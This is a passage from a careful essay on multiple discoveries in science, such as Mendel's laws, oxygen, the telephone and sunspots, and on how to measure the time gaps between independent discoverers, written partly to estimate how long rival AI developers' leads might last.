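# How far apart in time independent discoverers have been, and what this suggests about rival AI developers

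## Independent discoveries and the gaps between them

Two or more people often make the same discovery or invention independently. Sociologists of science call this a multiple discovery, or a multiple. The best-known examples are calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, put the number of recorded cases in the thousands.

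The time between independent discoveries has ranged from hours to decades. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed descriptions of a telephone on 14 February 1876, and the long litigation that followed depended on what the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber called "an interval of hours" in *The Superorganic* (1917). Sigmund Freud published an explanation of déjà vu in 1907 and later learned that a writer named Grasset had published much the same one in 1904. The friar Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and three botanists announced the same laws 34 years later, in 1900.

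### What counts as a multiple, and what counts as a gap

A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams made independently. The gap is the time between the first independent discovery and the next, unless another pair is named. The choice of pair can greatly change the gap. Four people are associated with the laws of inheritance, and the gap has been reported both as 34 years (from Mendel to the first botanist of 1900) and as a few weeks (from the first botanist to the third). Kroeber used the shorter figure. He held that genetics dated from 1900 and that Mendel's paper hardly counted, because nobody in the 1860s was ready for it.

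A later discovery is independent if the discoverer did not know of the earlier result, or even that someone had achieved it. Someone who hears only that a problem has been solved knows that the search is worthwhile and may guess where to look. Anyone who works from the earlier result, or from news of it, is therefore imitating, however much original work they do.

Independence is also hard to establish, even for the discoverer. Merton collected cases of cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. In 1956 the statistician W. Allen Wallis and a co-author published a textbook that numbered its tables by the page on which they appeared. A reader pointed out that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis replied that he was virtually certain the handbook was in his own office. He had no memory of opening it, but thought he might have looked at it once, forgotten,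 and then had the idea "fresh". He could not say whether this was an independent rediscovery after 24 years or unconscious borrowing. The physiologist Otto Loewi forgot an idea of his own. He woke one night with the idea for an experiment that proved the chemical transmission of nerve impulses, and learned years later from a former student that he had reported the basic idea eighteen years before that night. Merton reasoned that if people can forget their own ideas for so long, they can surely forget other people's. Freud's three-year gap rests on his own word, and he admitted elsewhere that he had read too widely in his youth to be sure which of his ideas were his own.

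The word "rediscovery" covers two different events. In the first, a result is forgotten, and a later researcher who has never heard of it finds it again. Merton compared this to a signal lost in noise that somebody has to send again, and he counted it as a multiple. The two discoveries are independent, so there is a real gap between them, often a long one. In the second, a later researcher comes across the old paper and recognizes its value. There is no gap to measure in this case because the result was discovered only once.

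*Multiple Discovery*, an entry in the 1999 *Encyclopedia of Creativity*, defines a singleton, the opposite of a multiple, as something "only invented or discovered once". It is safer to define it as a discovery *known* to have been made by only one person or team, because a second team may have left no trace. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that singletons are the cases that need special explanation. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes singletons, on this view, as "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that someone else was working toward the same discovery but gave up, or never published, once the first result was out.

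This is difficult to test as a general law, since a defender can describe any singleton as forestalled, but it is a sound warning about measurement. A singleton's gap is unknown and might have been a week or a century, so it would be a mistake to assume either.

### Mendel's laws, 1866 and 1900

Mendel's discovery is the standard example of a long gap, and it shows how much a pair of dates can leave out. He finished his work on peas in 1863, submitted the paper in 1865 and published it in 1866. When he crossed two pure lines that differed in one character, all the hybrids showed one parent's version of it; in the next generation, the other version came back in about a quarter of the plants. De Castro (2016), in *Johann Gregor Mendel*, follows the usual account, in which Hugo de Vries in the Netherlands, the German Carl Correns and the Austrian Erich von Tschermak each reached this result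 alone and only afterwards learned that Mendel had found it first. A 2026 review, *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, still describes the three as working "independently and almost simultaneously".

The sociologist Augustine Brannigan (1979), in *The Reification of Mendel*, re-examined the evidence and found that botanists had not wholly forgotten Mendel. W. O. Focke's 1881 German book on plant hybrids cited Mendel's pea paper fifteen times, though Focke thought it reported the same kind of results as earlier hybridists had. A Russian student, I. Schmalhausen, discussed the paper in an 1874 thesis and seems to have understood it. The American botanist L. H. Bailey, who had not read Mendel, copied the reference from Focke into an 1892 article and sent that article to De Vries.

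De Vries's first announcement in 1900 did not mention Mendel. A longer report did, and in a footnote De Vries wrote that he had learned of Mendel's paper after completing most of his experiments. Some historians suspect that he meant to leave Mendel out and changed his proofs when he saw what his rivals were about to print. Correns remarked drily on the "strange coincidence" that De Vries used Mendel's own terms, dominant and recessive. But Correns and Tschermak had themselves read Mendel during the winter of 1899–1900, before any of the three published, and *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*, a 2022 article, suggests that Correns first came across the paper as early as 1896.

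Of these gaps, the famous few weeks between the 1900 papers on Mendel's laws are the least informative. Correns received a reprint of De Vries's paper on 21 April 1900 and had his own findings ready for the press by the evening of the 22nd. Tschermak, who had defended a thesis on his experiments in January, also hurried into print when his copy arrived. The publication dates therefore show how quickly Correns and Tschermak reacted to De Vries's paper, but little or nothing about when each of the three had worked out the laws.

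The 34-year gap between publications is better supported. A gap of about that length requires only one of the three to have found the pattern before reading Mendel, and Brannigan accepts that Correns and Tschermak did become aware of it independently. De Vries had been watching hybrids split in this way during the 1890s, so the gap between the discoveries themselves might be some years shorter, though it would still be decades.

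Brannigan's deeper objection is that the men of 1866 and 1900 may not have discovered the same thing. On his reading, Mendel was asking an old question of the hybridists, whether crossing can produce new species. De Vries wanted to explain evolution by sudden mutations and thought Mendel's laws were a side issue. In 1901 he wrote to the English biologist William Bateson that Mendelism was "an exception to the general rule of crossing". Correns fixed the label "Mendel's Law" to the result. Brannigan points out that this suited Correns, who had just lost the race to De Vries, because it meant that De Vries had lost too. Mendel and the botanists of 1900 share the discovery if it is a numerical pattern in the offspring of hybrids, but the case is much weaker if it is a theory of heredity. Anyone who enters this episode in a list of multiples has to choose between the two descriptions, because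 the first adds a gap of 34 years to the list and the second adds none.

### Why measure gaps

The main reason for measuring these gaps is to find out how much difference the first discoverer made. Suppose that several teams are working on a problem without any contact, and that the first solves it at time *T*₁ and the next at time *T*₂. Without the first team, the others would have carried on as they did, and the world would have had its solution at *T*₂. The first team therefore brought the date forward by *T*₂ − *T*₁, which is the gap. A short gap suggests that the first discoverer changed the date very little. On this reckoning, without Bell, somebody else would have filed for a telephone the same day.

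Kroeber's argument depended on gaps being short, although he did not put it in those terms. He claimed that if Darwin and Wallace had both died early, others would have proposed natural selection "immediately, as history reckons time", and that without the three botanists who rediscovered Mendel's laws in 1900, six more would have announced them within another year. He offered no evidence for either claim. A second discoverer close behind the first makes a third more likely, but we cannot infer from this when the third would have arrived.

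Subtracting one discovery date from the other also assumes that the second team's date did not depend on the first team's existence. Rivals who know of each other may hurry, and then the gap is shorter than the wait would have been without the race.

A long gap doesn't prove a large effect either. Mendel was more than thirty years ahead, but hardly anyone used his work, so genetics would probably have started at about the same time without him. Merton objects more generally to the idea that making a discovery is enough to bring it into the common stock of science. When the two teams really were independent, it seems best to treat the gap as an upper limit on how much sooner other people could use the result because of the first discoverer. The actual figure is close to that limit when the first discoverer publishes and everyone takes notice, but it was near zero in Mendel's case.

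Short gaps can also add up, so a scientist who was only months ahead on each result could still have advanced a whole field. Merton argued that great scientists repeatedly make discoveries that others also make independently, and that replacing one of them would take a considerable number of lesser scientists, each making one or two of the same discoveries somewhat later.

Research funders have a more practical interest in these gaps. When Merton was writing, American and Soviet planners both worried about "wasteful duplication", a worry he thought partly misplaced. The record names the people who solved a problem but seldom shows how many others were still trying. Two solutions may have come a month apart because twenty groups were at work, and with a single group the wait could have been long. A funder who sees only the two solutions may wrongly conclude that one grant would have been enough.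 A gap is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of the size of the field, which historians can rarely supply.

The same interval is also the time during which only one party has the result, so the history of science looks useful to people who want to know how long a leading AI developer would be alone with a new capability. They care about the lag, which is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another reaching it, whether independently or by imitation. The lag can differ widely from the gap between independent discoveries. A scientist who learns that a rival has won usually drops the problem, because there is little credit for coming second, whereas a company whose rival gets there first has a strong reason to speed up.

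### A field that counted and seldom timed

Merton found that people had been noticing anew that discoveries come in multiples for at least a century and a half before his own time, which he took as a fitting confirmation. Kroeber gave the idea its influential modern form in 1917, collecting many examples to argue that the state of a civilisation, not individual talent, determines what people discover. He occasionally mentioned the timing, noting that the two predictions of Neptune came a few months apart and that two men liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877, but he did not tabulate the intervals. His sample was also not neutral. The linguist Edward Sapir, in his reply of the same year, *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, observed that Kroeber had "shrewdly enough" taken his examples from inventions and scientific theories, where the case against the individual is easiest to make.

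Five years later the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. According to Kelly (2010), they compiled it from scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. They concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place. Merton complained that the subject then made no progress for forty years. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples, but the trend he reported was a decline in fights over priority, from 92 per cent of multiples before 1700 to 33 per cent of those from the first half of the twentieth century. His definition put simultaneous discoveries and discoveries made years apart in the same class, which was reasonable for his purpose but doesn't help to establish how many years separated them.

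More recent work uses far more data but, for the most part, still counts discoverers without measuring the time between their discoveries. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displace the same earlier reference, meaning that later authors come to cite the new paper in place of the old one. They treat such papers as doing the same job and therefore as multiples. They found that the number of papers per multiple has a long tail, with more very large clusters than the Poisson model they attribute to Merton would allow. This finding doesn't show whether the discoveries in a cluster were a week apart or a generation apart.

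Measuring the gaps between known independent discoveries would not be enough, because the record includes only cases where the second discoverer finished before hearing about the first. Rivals who heard the news before they finished stopped work, and what might have been a long gap was recorded as a discovery by one person.

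## Choosing the dates that bound a gap

Even when both discoverers finished, the length of the gap depends on which dates are compared. A discoverer has an idea, gets it to work, writes it down, sends it to a journal or patent office, and sees it in print. Together these steps can take years, and two rivals rarely spend the same time on each.

| Date | What it marks | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
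| First idea | Someone thought of the approach | Had the idea occurred to several people? |
| Working result | The experiment succeeded, the device ran or the proof was complete | How far apart were the teams in ability? |
| Private record | The result existed by this date, on the evidence of a notebook, sketch or letter | The same, when nobody noted the day of the result itself |
| Submission or filing | The discoverer put a claim before a journal or patent office | Who has the better formal claim to priority? |
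| Publication | Other people could learn of the result and use it | How much sooner did the public have it? |

First ideas are the hardest to date because people usually recall them afterwards, often during a priority dispute, when they already know which of their ideas mattered. Patent filing dates are exact because an official stamps them, but an inventor can file before anything works. Publication dates are easy to find but include any delay caused by the printer or the referees. They also help in judging independence, since anyone who finishes after the first publication may have heard of it.

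Subtracting publication dates gives an estimate of how much sooner the public got a result. Estimating how soon a rival could have produced it requires the dates of working results, which for an AI company can mean an internal date well before the announcement. In either case, both dates should be of the same kind.

### Oxygen

Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a pharmacist's assistant in Uppsala, and Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, each isolated oxygen without knowing of the other's work. Salvi (2021), in *Discovering Oxygen*, uses Scheele's laboratory notebooks to date his success to 1771–72. Scheele heated manganese dioxide in concentrated sulphuric acid, collected the gas and could tell it from ordinary air. Orange, in *Oxygen and One God*, reports that Priestley got the gas by heating red mercuric oxide on 1 August 1774. Salvi puts Scheele at least two years ahead, but the range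 1771–72, taken literally, allows a gap of anywhere from 19 to 43 months.

Priestley, however, published first, in 1775. Scheele wrote his book that autumn and sent it to the printer in December, but it did not appear until the summer of 1777, partly because his patron, the chemist Torbern Bergman, repeated many of the experiments before writing an introduction. The preface to Scheele (1964), an English reprint of part of the book, also puts Scheele's printed account about two years after Priestley's.

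Scheele did his experiments roughly two or three years before Priestley but published about two years after him. Someone who compared only the lengths of these gaps might conclude that the choice of date hardly mattered, even though it changes who came first.

A gap between two different kinds of date means very little. On 30 September 1774, Scheele wrote to the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier and suggested a way to make oxygen from silver carbonate. That was 60 days after Priestley's experiment, but the gap is between an experiment and a letter, not between the two men's laboratory work.

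The gap also depends on whether a discoverer has to know what he has found. According to EBSCO's research guide, Priestley later realised that he had already made oxygen in 1771 and 1772, but had missed it because he believed nothing could be purer than ordinary air. If making the gas is enough, his dates overlap with Scheele's and nobody can say who came first. Requiring recognition seems better, because a gas that its maker takes for something else is no use to anyone.

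Without Priestley, the public would probably have waited for Scheele's book to learn about oxygen, so the two years between publications are a fair estimate of how much sooner Priestley made the discovery public. The public would have learned of it at about the same time even if Scheele had never worked on it. The gap between the experiments instead measures how far apart in time the two men made the discovery.

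Neither date should come from Lavoisier's work, though many accounts name him as a third discoverer. Priestley met him on a continental tour that began later in August 1774, and Salvi concludes that Lavoisier learned of the gas from Priestley and perhaps from Scheele. Lavoisier's contribution was to explain what oxygen does in combustion.

Even good secondary sources disagree about the dates. *Gases, God and the balance of nature*, a commentary on Priestley's work, dates the mercuric oxide experiment to August 1775, a year later than Orange does. Salvi gives the right day for the experiment but calls it the date of Priestley's announcement. A compiler who copied the later year would add twelve months to the gap between experiments.

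### The telephone

Bell filed a patent application at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876, and on the same day Gray filed a caveat, a notice of an invention that the inventor still meant to develop. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) traces how each man came to file, and the other dates in its account are much further apart.

Gray had the general idea first. On 1 January 1875, while testing equipment for sending several telegraph messages along one wire, he found he could imitate many vocal sounds. He concluded that a fairly simple device could transmit speech. Bell reached the same conclusion by that summer.

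In February 1876 both men described a more specific device, in which the speaker's voice moves a wire in a liquid, varying a circuit's resistance and so its current. Gray thought of this after watching two boys play with a tin-can telephone. Hounshell dates the episode to October 1875, more than three months before Gray acted on it, but a caption in the same article puts the idea only about two months before Gray's sketch of 11 February. Bell added his description of the liquid device to a draft application as an afterthought. Historians do not know when he thought of it, so the gap between the two men's first ideas of this device cannot be calculated.

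Bell was ahead of Gray in building a device. On 1 July 1875 he and his assistant transmitted what he called "vocal sounds", though not intelligible speech. He still had no telephone that could carry speech when he filed for his patent. IEEE's *Alexander Graham Bell* dates the first successful call to 10 March 1876, 25 days after the filing and three days after he received the patent. Gray dropped the matter on the advice of his attorney and his financial backer. Hounshell describes no working telephone of Gray's, so there is no second date from which to measure a gap.

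Gray's filing on the same day as Bell, 14 February 1876, is poor evidence that the public would have had telephones just as soon without Bell. In October 1875 Gray had written to his attorney that the talking telegraph had no commercial value at present, and he thought much the same after watching Bell demonstrate one in June 1876. Without Bell, Gray might well have filed and then left the idea alone.

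The two filings were made within a day of each other, but even their order is in dispute. Gray's attorney reported that the caveat had arrived later in the day than Bell's application, but The Delaware Gazette quotes Gray as saying that what evidence there was suggested the caveat had arrived first. The race itself may also have shortened the gap, because Bell immediately worked faster when he learned of Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874, and each man came to suspect the other of spying.

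### Sunspots and the choice of pair

When there are three or more discoverers, as with sunspots, the gap also depends on which pair is measured. People had seen large sunspots with the naked eye for millennia, so the discovery here is seeing them through a telescope. Most of the dates below come from *Sunspot numbers based on historic records in the 1610s* (Neuhäuser and Neuhäuser, 2016), and all are in the modern (Gregorian) calendar.

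| Observer | Best-supported date | Earliest date claimed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Harriot, England | 18 December 1610 | 18 December 1610 | None in his lifetime |
| Johannes and David Fabricius, Frisia | 9 March 1611 | 9 March 1611 | Autumn 1611 |
| Christoph Scheiner, Bavaria | 21 October 1611 | March 1611 | January 1612 |
| Galileo Galilei, Italy | 12 February 1612 | December 1610 | 1613 |

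On the best-supported dates, the gap from first to second is 81 days and the gap from first to last is 421 days. Anyone who reports a median gap should say how it was calculated, because the term could mean several things. The three successive gaps are 81, 226 and 114 days, with a median of 114. The delays behind Harriot are 81, 307 and 421 days, with a median of 307.

The first-to-second gap measures the leader's advantage. The first-to-last gap measures the spread of the whole group, and it tends to grow as historians find more discoverers, because an extra name can lengthen it but never shorten it. An extra name can either lengthen or shorten the first-to-second gap. Harriot's notebooks came to light only in the late eighteenth century, as the High Altitude Observatory's *Thomas Harriot (1560–1621)* recounts. Before then, the list of sunspot discoverers would have begun with the Fabricius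 family, 226 days ahead of Scheiner. Adding Harriot cut the first-to-second gap to 81 days and raised the first-to-last gap from 340 days to 421.

The figures change again if we accept the observers' own claims. Galileo wrote in June 1612 that he had begun observing sunspots in December 1610, and Scheiner, in a book published between 1626 and 1630, dated his first sighting to March 1611. If both claims are true, the first two observers saw sunspots less than three weeks apart, and all four first saw them within about four months.

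These claims also affect who belongs in the table. Galileo's first surviving drawings date from after Scheiner's letters appeared in print, so his independence depends on the earlier observations he claimed. Scheiner insisted that no rumour had prompted him, but Adam Tanner, a fellow Jesuit in the same town, wrote that an uncertain rumour about the matter had arrived there before 21 October 1611. The rumour doesn't matter if Scheiner really started in March, but he may have heard it if he started in October. The German astronomer Simon Marius, who saw sunspots on 13 August 1611, is easier to exclude, because he was shown them by a visitor who had been a student at Wittenberg at the same time as Johannes Fabricius.

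Counting only publication rules out Harriot and puts Fabricius first. According to the Chandra X-ray Observatory, his pamphlet was ready for the autumn book fair in Frankfurt but gave no dates for the observations. The exact day in March comes from an almanac that David Fabricius prepared for 1615. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* places Scheiner's first printed letters in January 1612, a few months after the pamphlet.

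Some multiples have far more uneven gaps than this one. Whitty's *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2018) describes the classification of the semiregular tilings, patterns that cover a plane with regular polygons of more than one kind. Kepler published it in 1619, and others found it again in 1887, 1905 and 1907. The successive gaps are 268, 18 and 2 years, so a single figure for this case could be anywhere from 2 to 288 years, depending on which dates are chosen.

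### Rounding to years and mixing calendars

Many lists, including the early ones, give only the year of each discovery. Two discoveries made almost twelve months apart in the same calendar year therefore have a recorded gap of zero, while two made a day apart, on 31 December and 1 January, have a recorded gap of one year. A recorded gap of *n* years, where *n* is at least 1, means the true gap was between *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 years.

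The sunspot dates show that listing discoveries by year can make the longer of two gaps look shorter. Harriot and the Fabricius family were 81 days apart, but the list makes the gap one year because the dates fall in 1610 and 1611. The gap between the Fabricius family and Scheiner was 226 days, which the list reduces to zero because both dates fall in 1611.

Recording only the year of each discovery distorts the mean gap less than the median or the longest gap. If discoveries fall evenly through the year, a true gap of *g* years, where *g* is less than 1, crosses a New Year with probability *g*. Out of 120 gaps of one month each, about ten would be recorded as one year and the other 110 as zero. The mean of the recorded gaps is still one month, but the median is zero and the longest is a year. Year-level dates are adequate for Mendel's 34-year gap but nearly useless for estimating what share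 of gaps were shorter than six months.

Mixing calendars can add a further error. England and Protestant Germany still used the Julian calendar in the 1610s, ten days behind the Gregorian, so modern accounts date Harriot's observation to either 8 or 18 December. Comparing Harriot's Julian date with Fabricius's Gregorian date gives a gap of 91 days instead of the correct 81.

The discovery of Jupiter's moons has both problems. Galileo first saw them on 7 January 1610. Marius first recorded them on 29 December 1609, so a list that gives only years would put him a year ahead. But Marius used the Julian calendar, and his date corresponds to 8 January 1610 in the Gregorian calendar. Going by the written records, Galileo was first by a day, and Astronomy's *Who really discovered Jupiter’s four large moons?* concludes the same. Marius said he had first seen the moons in November, which would put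 him four to eight weeks ahead, but he wrote nothing down at the time.

### How the definition changes the gap

A gap also depends on how much two results must have in common to count as the same discovery. A broad definition often lengthens the gap by admitting forerunners. If inventing the telephone means building any electrical device that reproduces a voice, the German schoolmaster Johann Reis has a claim from 1861, and the gap to Bell is about 15 years. *The Oxygen Cascade from Atmosphere to Mitochondria* mentions two seventeenth-century forerunners in the study of oxygen, Michael Sendivogius and John Mayow, but does not call them discoverers. If Mayow, who died in 1679, counted as one, the gap to Scheele's discovery would be more than ninety years.

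A broad definition of a discovery can also shorten a gap, because different results from the same few years then count as one. The conservation of energy is a standard example of simultaneous discovery, but the historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, saw only the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces from which others soon built the theory. Whitty suggests that mathematicians can do better by comparing individual theorems, which have exact statements. This still leaves some room for judgement. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported an important theorem about flows through networks in 1954, and Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in 1956. The gap is two years if the restricted version counts as the same discovery, and otherwise there is no gap to measure.

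The Aharonov–Bohm effect is a more seriously disputed case. When a beam of electrons splits in two and recombines, it forms an interference pattern of light and dark bands. Quantum theory predicts that a magnetic field enclosed between the two paths will shift the pattern, even if the electrons never pass through the field. This prediction surprised physicists, who had regarded the magnetic vector potential, which is present even outside the field, as a mathematical convenience with no observable effects.

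Sarafoglou, Kafatos and Beall (2012), in *Simultaneity in the Scientific Enterprise*, count three independent discoveries of the Aharonov–Bohm effect: by Walter Franz in 1939, by Werner Ehrenberg and Raymond Siday in 1949, and by Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm in 1959. They add that the relation between the last two is still controversial.

The evidence for 1939 is the abstract of a talk that Franz gave in Danzig that May. Hiley (2013), in *The Early History of the Aharonov-Bohm Effect*, reprints it. Franz's condition for a bright band was

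*mv*Δ*s* + *e*Φ/*c* = *nh*

where *mv* is the electron's momentum, Δ*s* the difference in length between the two paths, Φ the magnetic flux enclosed between them and *n* a whole number; *e*, *c* and *h* are physical constants. The second term depends only on the enclosed flux, so the formula already implies the effect. But Franz went on to discuss electrons whose paths curve in the field, and Hiley could not establish whether he realised that they need not enter it. Franz did say so plainly in 1965, but by then Aharonov and Bohm's paper was six years old.

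Ehrenberg and Siday left no such doubt. They considered a field confined to a region that the electrons do not enter, proved that the vector potential outside it could not be zero everywhere, and sketched an experiment to detect the shift. Their title, "The Refractive Index in Electron Optics and the Principles of Dynamics", did not indicate any of this, and Siday remarked in about 1957 that nobody had contacted them about the paper.

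Aharonov and Bohm treated the effect more thoroughly and added an electric version. In an interview, *Theoretical Discovery, Experiment, and Controversy in the Aharonov-Bohm Effect* (Aharonov and Hetzroni, 2025), Aharonov recalls that he thought of the electric version first and the magnetic one after a summer school in 1957 or 1958. He says he did not know that physicists considered potentials unphysical, and would never have thought of the effect if he had known. This supports his independence, although he was recalling events from more than sixty years earlier.

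If the discovery is that electron interference depends on the enclosed magnetic flux, all three dates count, and the second and third discoveries came ten and twenty years after the first. If it is that the pattern shifts even when the electrons stay outside the field, Franz's date is doubtful, which leaves a single gap of ten years. Sturrock and Groves (2009), in *Concerning the Quantum Interference Effects Associated with Electric and Magnetic Potentials*, would name the magnetic effect after Ehrenberg and Siday and keep "Aharonov–Bohm" for the electric one. Under that division, the electric effect was discovered only once, because Ehrenberg and Siday included an electric term in their general formula but set it to zero. The second definition seems the most defensible for a list of gaps, because the shift outside the field is the surprising prediction and both later papers clearly contain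 it.

Whichever definition a compiler uses, they should settle it before looking up the dates. Someone who already knows the dates can make the gap short or long by adjusting the definition, much as Kroeber did when he dated the start of genetics to 1900 and left Mendel out.

### A checklist for recording a case

1. Write the discovery down in one sentence, including what counts as a working result, before looking up any dates.
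2. For each discoverer, enter every available date under its kind. Name the document behind it and note whether the discoverer wrote it at the time or recalled it later.
3. Keep days and months where they exist, use a range where they don't, and convert everything to one calendar.
4. Note what each discoverer could have heard, and when. Leave out anyone who knew of the earlier result.
5. Subtract dates of the same kind and keep the sign.
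6. For three or more discoverers, keep the full list of dates and name the pair behind any gap.
7. Recalculate with the most plausible rival definition and with any disputed date, and report both figures if they differ much.

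## Gaps in the historical lists of multiple discoveries

The three main collections of multiple discoveries are Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list of 148, the 264 that Merton and Barber examined, and the 579 that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton analysed in 1979. The distribution of gaps is easiest to calculate from the 1922 list, because Ogburn and Thomas printed a year beside most of the names. The median gap between the first and second discoverers on that list is three years. More than a third of the pairs share a calendar year, and about a quarter are more than ten years apart.

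### How the compilers chose and dated their cases

According to their own note to the list, Ogburn and Thomas took the cases from histories of astronomy, mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and other fields, and followed the usual account where the histories disagreed. Their years are therefore second-hand, although Kelly describes them combing through scientists' letters and notebooks. They put a question mark after doubtful years and gave no year for some discoverers.

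In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas wanted to show that multiple discoveries were common, not to find every case, and they admitted that it was sometimes hard to say whether two people had made the same contribution. They left out the circulation of the blood, which would have added a gap of 45 years, because Andrea Cesalpino's work of 1571 and William Harvey's of 1616 seemed too different. They included the nebular hypothesis, the idea that the solar system condensed from a cloud, with a gap of 41 years, although Laplace's version of 1796 had more scientific detail than Kant's of 1755.

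The second collection is the basis of Merton's *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). The usual count is 264 cases, though the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) gives 261. Merton thought evidence about multiples was easy to find in scientists' diaries, letters, notebooks, papers and biographies, so his collection could draw on private dates as well as published ones.

Simonton's collection is the largest, but none of the tests in his 1979 study measured how long the second discoverer took. According to his summary in *Select Publication Abstracts*, he wanted to know whether multiples came from the spirit of the times, from genius or from chance. He tested how many people made each discovery, and whether eminent scientists took part in more multiples or were more often first. Chance explained the results best, followed by the spirit of the times. His 2004 book, *Creativity in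 Science*, does discuss the time between discoveries as one of the characteristics of multiples.

### A distribution from the 1922 list

Each gap below is the difference in calendar years between the two earliest dated discoverers for an entry in Ogburn and Thomas's list. Where the list gives a range of years, the calculation uses the first. It includes names and dates marked with a question mark, and counts people joined by a hyphen, such as Napier-Briggs, as one party.

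Twenty of the 148 entries have too few dates to calculate a gap. Seven have no dates at all, ten have a date for only one party, two have a single span of years covering all parties, and one has only "prior to 1659" for Boyle and Hooke's air gun. These twenty are numbers 33, 43, 48, 53, 57, 66, 68, 77, 78, 88, 90, 93, 94, 101, 102, 103, 114, 119, 135 and 140. The gaps for the other 128 are distributed as follows.

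| Recorded gap | First to second discoverer | First to last discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | 48 (38%) | 45 (35%) |
| 1–2 years | 15 (12%) | 16 (13%) |
| 3–5 years | 19 (15%) | 18 (14%) |
| 6–10 years | 15 (12%) | 10 (8%) |
| Over 10 years | 31 (24%) | 39 (30%) |
| Median | 3 years | 3 years |
| Mean | 9.7 years | 13.1 years |

These ten entries show how the rules work.

| No. | Discovery | Years in the list | First-to-second gap | Comment |
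|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Sunspots | Galileo, Fabricius, Scheiner and Harriot, all 1611 | 0 | Could be anything under twelve months |
| 17 | Decimal fractions | Rudolff? 1530, Stevin 1585, Bürgi 1592, Beyer? 1603 | 55 | 7 without the two doubtful names |
| 20 | Logarithms | Napier-Briggs 1614, Bürgi 1620 | 6 | Napier and Briggs count as one party |
| 22 | Calculus | Newton 1671, Leibniz 1676 | 5 | Neither year is a year of publication |
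| 34 | Radix method of making logarithms | Briggs 1624, Flower 1771, three others by 1806 | 147 | The longest gap in the list |
| 37 | Elliptic functions | Legendre 1811–28, Abel 1826–29, Jacobi 1829 | 15 | 1 if the last year of each range is used |
| 46 | Oxygen | Scheele 1774, Priestley 1774 | 0 | Notebooks put Scheele earlier |
| 82 | Conservation of energy | Mayer 1843; Joule, Helmholtz, Colding and Thomson 1847 | 4 | 0 without Mayer |
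| 109 | Incandescent light | Jobard-de Clangey 1838, Starr 1846 | 8 | The list calls these claims |
| 132 | Laws of heredity | Mendel 1865; De Vries, Correns and Tschermak 1900 | 35 | 34 from Mendel's publication |

The median doesn't depend much on the rules. Using the last year of each range instead of the first lowers it to 2.5 years. In 14 entries the gap depends on a name or date with a question mark, and dropping those entries lowers the median to 2 years and the share over ten years to 22 per cent. Six of the 128 entries name people without giving dates for them. The steamboat, for example, has five claimants, but its gap of five years comes from the only two with dates, William Symington (1802) and Robert Fulton (1807). A date for any of the other three could change that gap.

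Later writers repeat a breakdown of Merton's cases in which about a fifth fell within one year and about a third were ten years or more apart. These figures are second-hand and unconfirmed, and need checking against the 1961 paper before they are used in an estimate. If they are right, Merton's collection has a far smaller share of short gaps than Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list. The two would differ less on long gaps, since 27 per cent of the first-to-second gaps in the 1922 list, and 33 per cent of the first-to-last gaps, are ten years or more. Part of the difference in short gaps might come from which pair of discoverers Merton measured, but 35 per cent of the 1922 cases fall in a single year even when measured from first to last.

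### Where other accounts give different dates

At least two cases in the same-year group do not belong there. With the corrected dates, the recorded gap is one year for sunspots and two or three years for oxygen. Kelly's blog, The Technium, puts Scheele only one year ahead of Priestley, but even that gap would exclude oxygen from the group.

For logarithms, even the order is uncertain. Ogburn and Thomas put Napier and Briggs six years ahead of Joost Bürgi, whereas The Technium puts Bürgi three years ahead of them. Because the order is reversed, the two estimates of relative timing differ by nine years, although the lengths of the gaps differ by only three.

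Some errors don't change the recorded gap. The list dates both predictions of Neptune to 1845 and The Technium dates both to 1846, so the gap is zero either way. Two entries date a discovery to before the discoverer was born. Humphry Davy, born in 1778, is listed among five people who solved the problem of respiration in 1777. The gap stays at zero without him because the other four share that year. Lorenz Oken, born in 1779, is listed as having proposed in 1776 that the skull is made of modified vertebrae. He published the idea in 1807, 17 years after the date given for Goethe's, so the entry stays in the over-ten group but with Goethe first. These mistakes don't change the totals, but they are a good reason to check any single entry before relying on it.

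Retelling can shorten the reported gap between discoveries. Kelly lists the electrolysis of aluminium among discoveries made "within a month or so" of each other. Ogburn and Thomas give 1885 for Cowles, 1886 for Hall and 1887 for Héroult, which puts each a year after the one before. Leaving out Cowles and moving Héroult's date to 1886 would be enough to make the discoveries look nearly simultaneous.

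The light bulb entry has the opposite problem because it lists too few names. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history by Robert Friedel and Paul Israel that names 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Ogburn and Thomas list two parties, neither of which includes Edison or his English rival Joseph Swan. The eight-year gap they record therefore separates only two of many claimants. If all 23 were listed by date, the gap between the first and second could be quite different, and it can't be worked out from the existing entry.

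The list also mixes dates of private discovery with dates of publication. It dates Newton's inverse-square law of gravity to 1666, two decades before he published it. It dates natural selection to 1858 for both Darwin and Wallace, the year their papers became public, although Darwin had been working on the theory for about twenty years. If the list dated Darwin's work the way it dates Newton's, the gap of zero between Darwin and Wallace would become one of the longer gaps in the list. Using publication dates throughout would eliminate Newton's 18-year lead over Edmond Halley on the inverse-square law.

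### Why the mean misleads

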